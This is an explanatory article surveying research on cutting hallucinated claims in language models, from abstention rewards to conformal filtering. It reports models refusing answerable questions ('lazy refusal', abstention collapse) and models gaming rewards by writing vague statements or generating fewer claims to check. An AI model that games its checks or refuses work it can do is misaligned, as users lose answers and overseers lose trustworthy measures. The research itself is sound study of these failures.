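Training has reduced invented content the most in published tests. Rewarding small models for saying "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer cut their wrong answers by more than half, though some models trained this way stopped answering questions they could get right. Prompting takes less work than training but is less reliable, and filters can remove unsupported claims after the model has written them. Nearly all of these methods make an answer agree with its source. They wouldn't have stopped Perplexity from repeating the hoaxers' prevalence figure for bixonimania, because that figure was in the source.

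### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to warn the model that the input may be wrong. When Omar and colleagues added a one-line caution, models accepted fake medical details about a third less often. But a general request for accuracy can make the problem worse, as it did when Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries without inaccuracies.

Allowing a model to abstain doesn't always prevent wrong answers, and it can make the model decline questions it could answer. In tests for *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to 71% of one set of short factual questions, even though the prompt told it to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from answering 91% of the questions it was able to answer to only 51% when it was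 given the option to abstain.

Users can also ask a model to quote the relevant passage before explaining it. If the page has nothing about prevalence, the model has nothing to quote, which should make it less likely to add a figure. The closest evidence comes from *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in which models rated claims against a reference text. Asking them to highlight the evidence first didn't reliably improve the ratings. Those models were checking claims rather than writing explanations, so quoting may still help with writing. Even if it doesn't, the quote gives the user a phrase to search for on the page.

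### Fine-tuning on marked mistakes

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can lower the probability of the words a model tends to invent. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) first looked for those words. They had four small models summarize news articles and chat conversations, then used GPT-4o to mark every stretch of text that was inconsistent with the original. In one conversation, Robert asks Pam to text him the address of a balloon shop, but a summary has Robert providing it. Only a few words are wrong, so penalizing the whole summary would also teach the model to avoid the accurate parts.

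The researchers compared three ways of using the marks. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training for the marked words, making them less likely. Unlikelihood training rewards the model for giving more probability to other words in the same position. For task vector negation, they trained one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then added the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracted the second's.

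All three methods helped a little. On the conversations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.58 out of 5 for consistency after training on faithful summaries alone, 4.64 with gradient ascent, 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.76 with task vector negation. GPT-4o did both the marking and the scoring, so the models may have partly learned its preferences, but a separate automatic score also rose. Nobody checked GPT-4o's marks against human ones. Giving gradient ascent too much weight also destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text.

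### Rewards for admitting ignorance

Scoring answers only as right or wrong gives models an incentive to guess. To remove it, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave small models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, the model writes several responses to each question, and those that score above average become more likely. If every attempted answer is wrong, abstaining scores above average and the model learns to do it. If right answers outnumber wrong ones, abstaining scores below average and becomes rarer.

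The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model also had search results.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward that favours abstaining over errors | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the new reward led to about 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about four fewer right ones. That tradeoff makes sense for medical questions, though perhaps not for a pub quiz.

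An older method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to every question it got wrong in all 256 attempts. Across four sets of questions without search results, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, but it also cut the correct ones from 22.7% to 9.8%. With Wei and colleagues' reward, the same model had almost as few wrong answers (12.9%) and nearly twice as many correct ones (18.6%).

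These rewards require an answer key, and nobody has one for questions such as what causes a disease mentioned on only one web page. The rewards can help with those questions only if the model applies a habit it learned from questions with known answers.

### Models that stop answering

A penalty for errors can make a model refuse to answer almost every question. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with such a penalty on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering an easy question fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to respond, it still got 94% to 97% of the easy questions right.

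The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions alone, the model kept answering the easy ones. Developers usually add a second force to training that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show mathematically that this force fades along with the reward signal as the probability of answering approaches zero. In a single run, a larger model collapsed just as fast and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

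*KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse with the same three rewards that Wei and colleagues used successfully. The difference may lie in the questions. According to Che and colleagues' analysis, a model collapses only if answering every question would lose points on average, and questions that come with search results may be easy enough to prevent that. Models that can run their own searches have another reason to refuse too often, because refusing takes less work than a search with several steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". Its remedy is a smaller reward for refusing a question that the model often gets right.

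Che and colleagues recommend leaving abstention out of training. The model always answers and gives a confidence estimate, and training rewards correct answers and accurate estimates. Software then withholds low-confidence answers from users. In the small model, this raised the share of answers confident enough to show from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A separate component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that confidence the model states in words would work as well.

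### Letting the user set the standard

A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow a target in the prompt, such as being right at least 90% of the time when it answers. The work started from the penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer loses 1 point if the target is 50% and 9 points if it is 90%.

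An earlier attempt failed because the training software divided each group's scores by their spread. Suppose half of a group's answers are wrong and the other half abstain. Dividing by the spread gives the same result whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the model never learns that the targets differ. He and colleagues removed that division and shrank the rewards for high targets as training went on, to keep them from outweighing the rest.

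As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. It did far worse on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions of which it could answer only about 5% correctly. Its accuracy on that set was 38 percentage points below the target on average. Those questions are the most like thinly sourced claims, because the model mostly lacks the facts.

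*CalibraRL* (2026) penalizes wrong answers more when the model is more confident. For each wrong answer, the model loses 1 point plus a multiple of its squared confidence. If the multiple is 1, it loses 1.81 points at 90% confidence and 1.09 at 30%. This discourages bluffing more directly than a flat penalty, though a flat one is easier to explain to a user.

### Rewards for accurate long answers

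A long answer, such as a description of a disease, can be partly right, so it needs a different reward. One option is to reward the share of claims that a search supports. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tried this on Qwen3-8B and found that the model learned to write vague, trivially true statements. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) also reports unintended results from rewarding factuality alone, and notes that checking one answer claim by claim can take several minutes. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a version of this reward that gives extra credit for detail and relevance, to prevent very short answers.

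*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* did better with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. The share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, while the helpfulness score barely changed. Biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but nearly all the claims the model stopped making were false, since the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

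This reward can miss details invented about thinly sourced claims, because it penalizes contradictions but not additions. An invented treatment for an obscure disease goes unpenalized if no document discusses the treatment. The researchers also discarded training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, because answers are hard to check against so little evidence. That was sensible, but it meant the model was not trained on claims that rest on only one or two documents.

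Companies are interested in these methods. Researchers from Meta worked on *TruthRL*, and He and colleagues' project was based at ByteDance. Both teams trained open models that are small by current standards, so their papers don't show how either company trains its own chatbots. The behaviour of released models is indirect evidence of how they were trained. GPT-5-mini declined far more questions than o4-mini in Kalai and colleagues' comparison, so OpenAI had evidently changed something.

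### A checker that can't see the draft

A model that checks a draft answer may be swayed by how convincing it sounds. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, hides the draft from the checker to try to prevent this. One model plays three roles in turn. The solver uses a set of documents to answer a question, the proposer turns each number in that answer into a new question, and the checker answers the new questions using only the documents.

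For example, one answer about a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe includes the claim that 78% of patients have a certain sleep disorder. The proposer generates a question about what percentage of patients have it, and the checker searches the documents for the figure. If the checker finds a different number or none, the whole answer scores −1. It scores 0 only if every number matches. This training method is meant to make the model write better first drafts.

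After training on biomedical questions, Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate on FACTS Grounding rose from 57.1% to 85.2%, while Qwen3-8B's rose only from 52.4% to about 64%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues saved many versions of the model during training and reported the one with the best average on the same tests. They also didn't try a checker that could see the draft, so the gains may not come from hiding it.

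The model lowered its risk by producing fewer questions to check. Requiring at least three questions per answer largely stopped this. The method also checks only numbers, so it could catch an invented prevalence figure but not an invented cause. And it penalizes true background knowledge that isn't in the documents. If they don't mention when the Eiffel Tower opened, it penalizes a correct "1889" as much as an invented date.

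Another approach needs no training. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, had a model write several summaries and split them into sentences. Software then built a new summary from sentences that were relevant, well supported by the source and not repetitive. When Llama 3 8B summarized groups of news articles, this raised its score on one automatic test of how well the source supports the summary from 60.5 to 83.2. Human readers found the new summaries more consistent with the source but slightly less coherent.

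### Filtering with a guarantee

Conformal filtering removes doubtful claims from a finished answer and gives a mathematical guarantee about what remains. Suppose a developer wants at least 90% of answers to contain no false claims. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect 99 answers to typical questions and label every claim in them as true or false.
2. Have a model score each claim for how well a reference text supports it.
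3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off score that would remove all its false claims.
4. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest, and apply the 90th to all future answers.

The guarantee comes from how the cut-offs rank. A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, though nobody knows what it is. If the new question is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its cut-off is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

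The guarantee depends on the new question being "of the same kind" as the old ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, and it means that swapping the new question with any of the old ones wouldn't change the probabilities. The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If most of the questions are about common diseases, a filter could meet the 90% target overall and still fail much more often on obscure ones.

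Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They first set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers without false claims could then fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. Next, they replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding similar falsehoods to the labelled answers made the cut-off stricter, which restored the guarantee but left many more answers with no claims.

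An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains nothing false, so high targets are easy to meet but not very useful. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the reference text contained enough to answer the question. A single sentence on an obscure page rarely does, and when it doesn't, the filter can at best reduce the answer to that sentence.

### When the source is false

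Suppose a web page gives a false prevalence figure for a made-up disease, and a model repeats the figure and invents a cause. The remedies affect the repeated figure and the invented cause differently.

| Remedy | The invented cause | The false figure on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Sometimes prevents it | Sometimes prevents it |
| Fine-tuning on marked mistakes | Makes it less likely | No effect |
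| Checker that can't see the draft | No effect, as it checks only numbers | Confirms it |
| Conformal filtering | Usually removes it | Keeps it |
| Weighing the sources | No direct effect | Can expose it |
| Labelling each sentence's origin | Shows that the model added it | Shows that it came from the page |

Rewards based on correct answers don't fit neatly into the table. In principle, they could train a model not to rely on bad pages, because the answer key doesn't depend on what the pages contain. But a developer would have to include bad pages in the training and know which ones were bad.

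Weighing sources means judging their quality and how many are independent. Suppose a disease has a 5% chance of being real before anyone searches for it, and a page describing it is four times as likely to exist if the disease is real. One such page raises the chance to 17%. Three independent pages raise it to 77%, because the odds rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If two of the pages copied the third, the chance is still about 17%. A model that counts links will therefore be far too confident, and software would have to compare wording, dates and references to find the copies.

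It is hard to judge the quality of evidence with a simple rule. Accepting whatever peer-reviewed journals publish would have meant accepting bixonimania for over a year, until Cureus retracted the paper that cited it. A requirement for several independent sources would exclude real diseases known only from one case report. It is safer for the model to tell the user what the evidence is, for example, "The only source for this disease is a blog post, and it doesn't give a cause."

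Software can then compare each sentence with the source, as a filter does, but label the unsupported ones as the model's own instead of deleting them. The reader keeps true background knowledge, such as the Ming dynasty remark about the Great Wall, and knows to check it elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a small entailment model judged support about as well as large language models did, and by their estimates it needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b.

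Readers may ignore the labels, as many ignored the warning in Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health advice. They may also take "from the source" to mean "true". To prevent that, a model could add the case against the claim, since arguments on both sides slightly reduced acceptance of wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' study. But the model would need real evidence for that case, because it can also invent reasons to doubt a claim.
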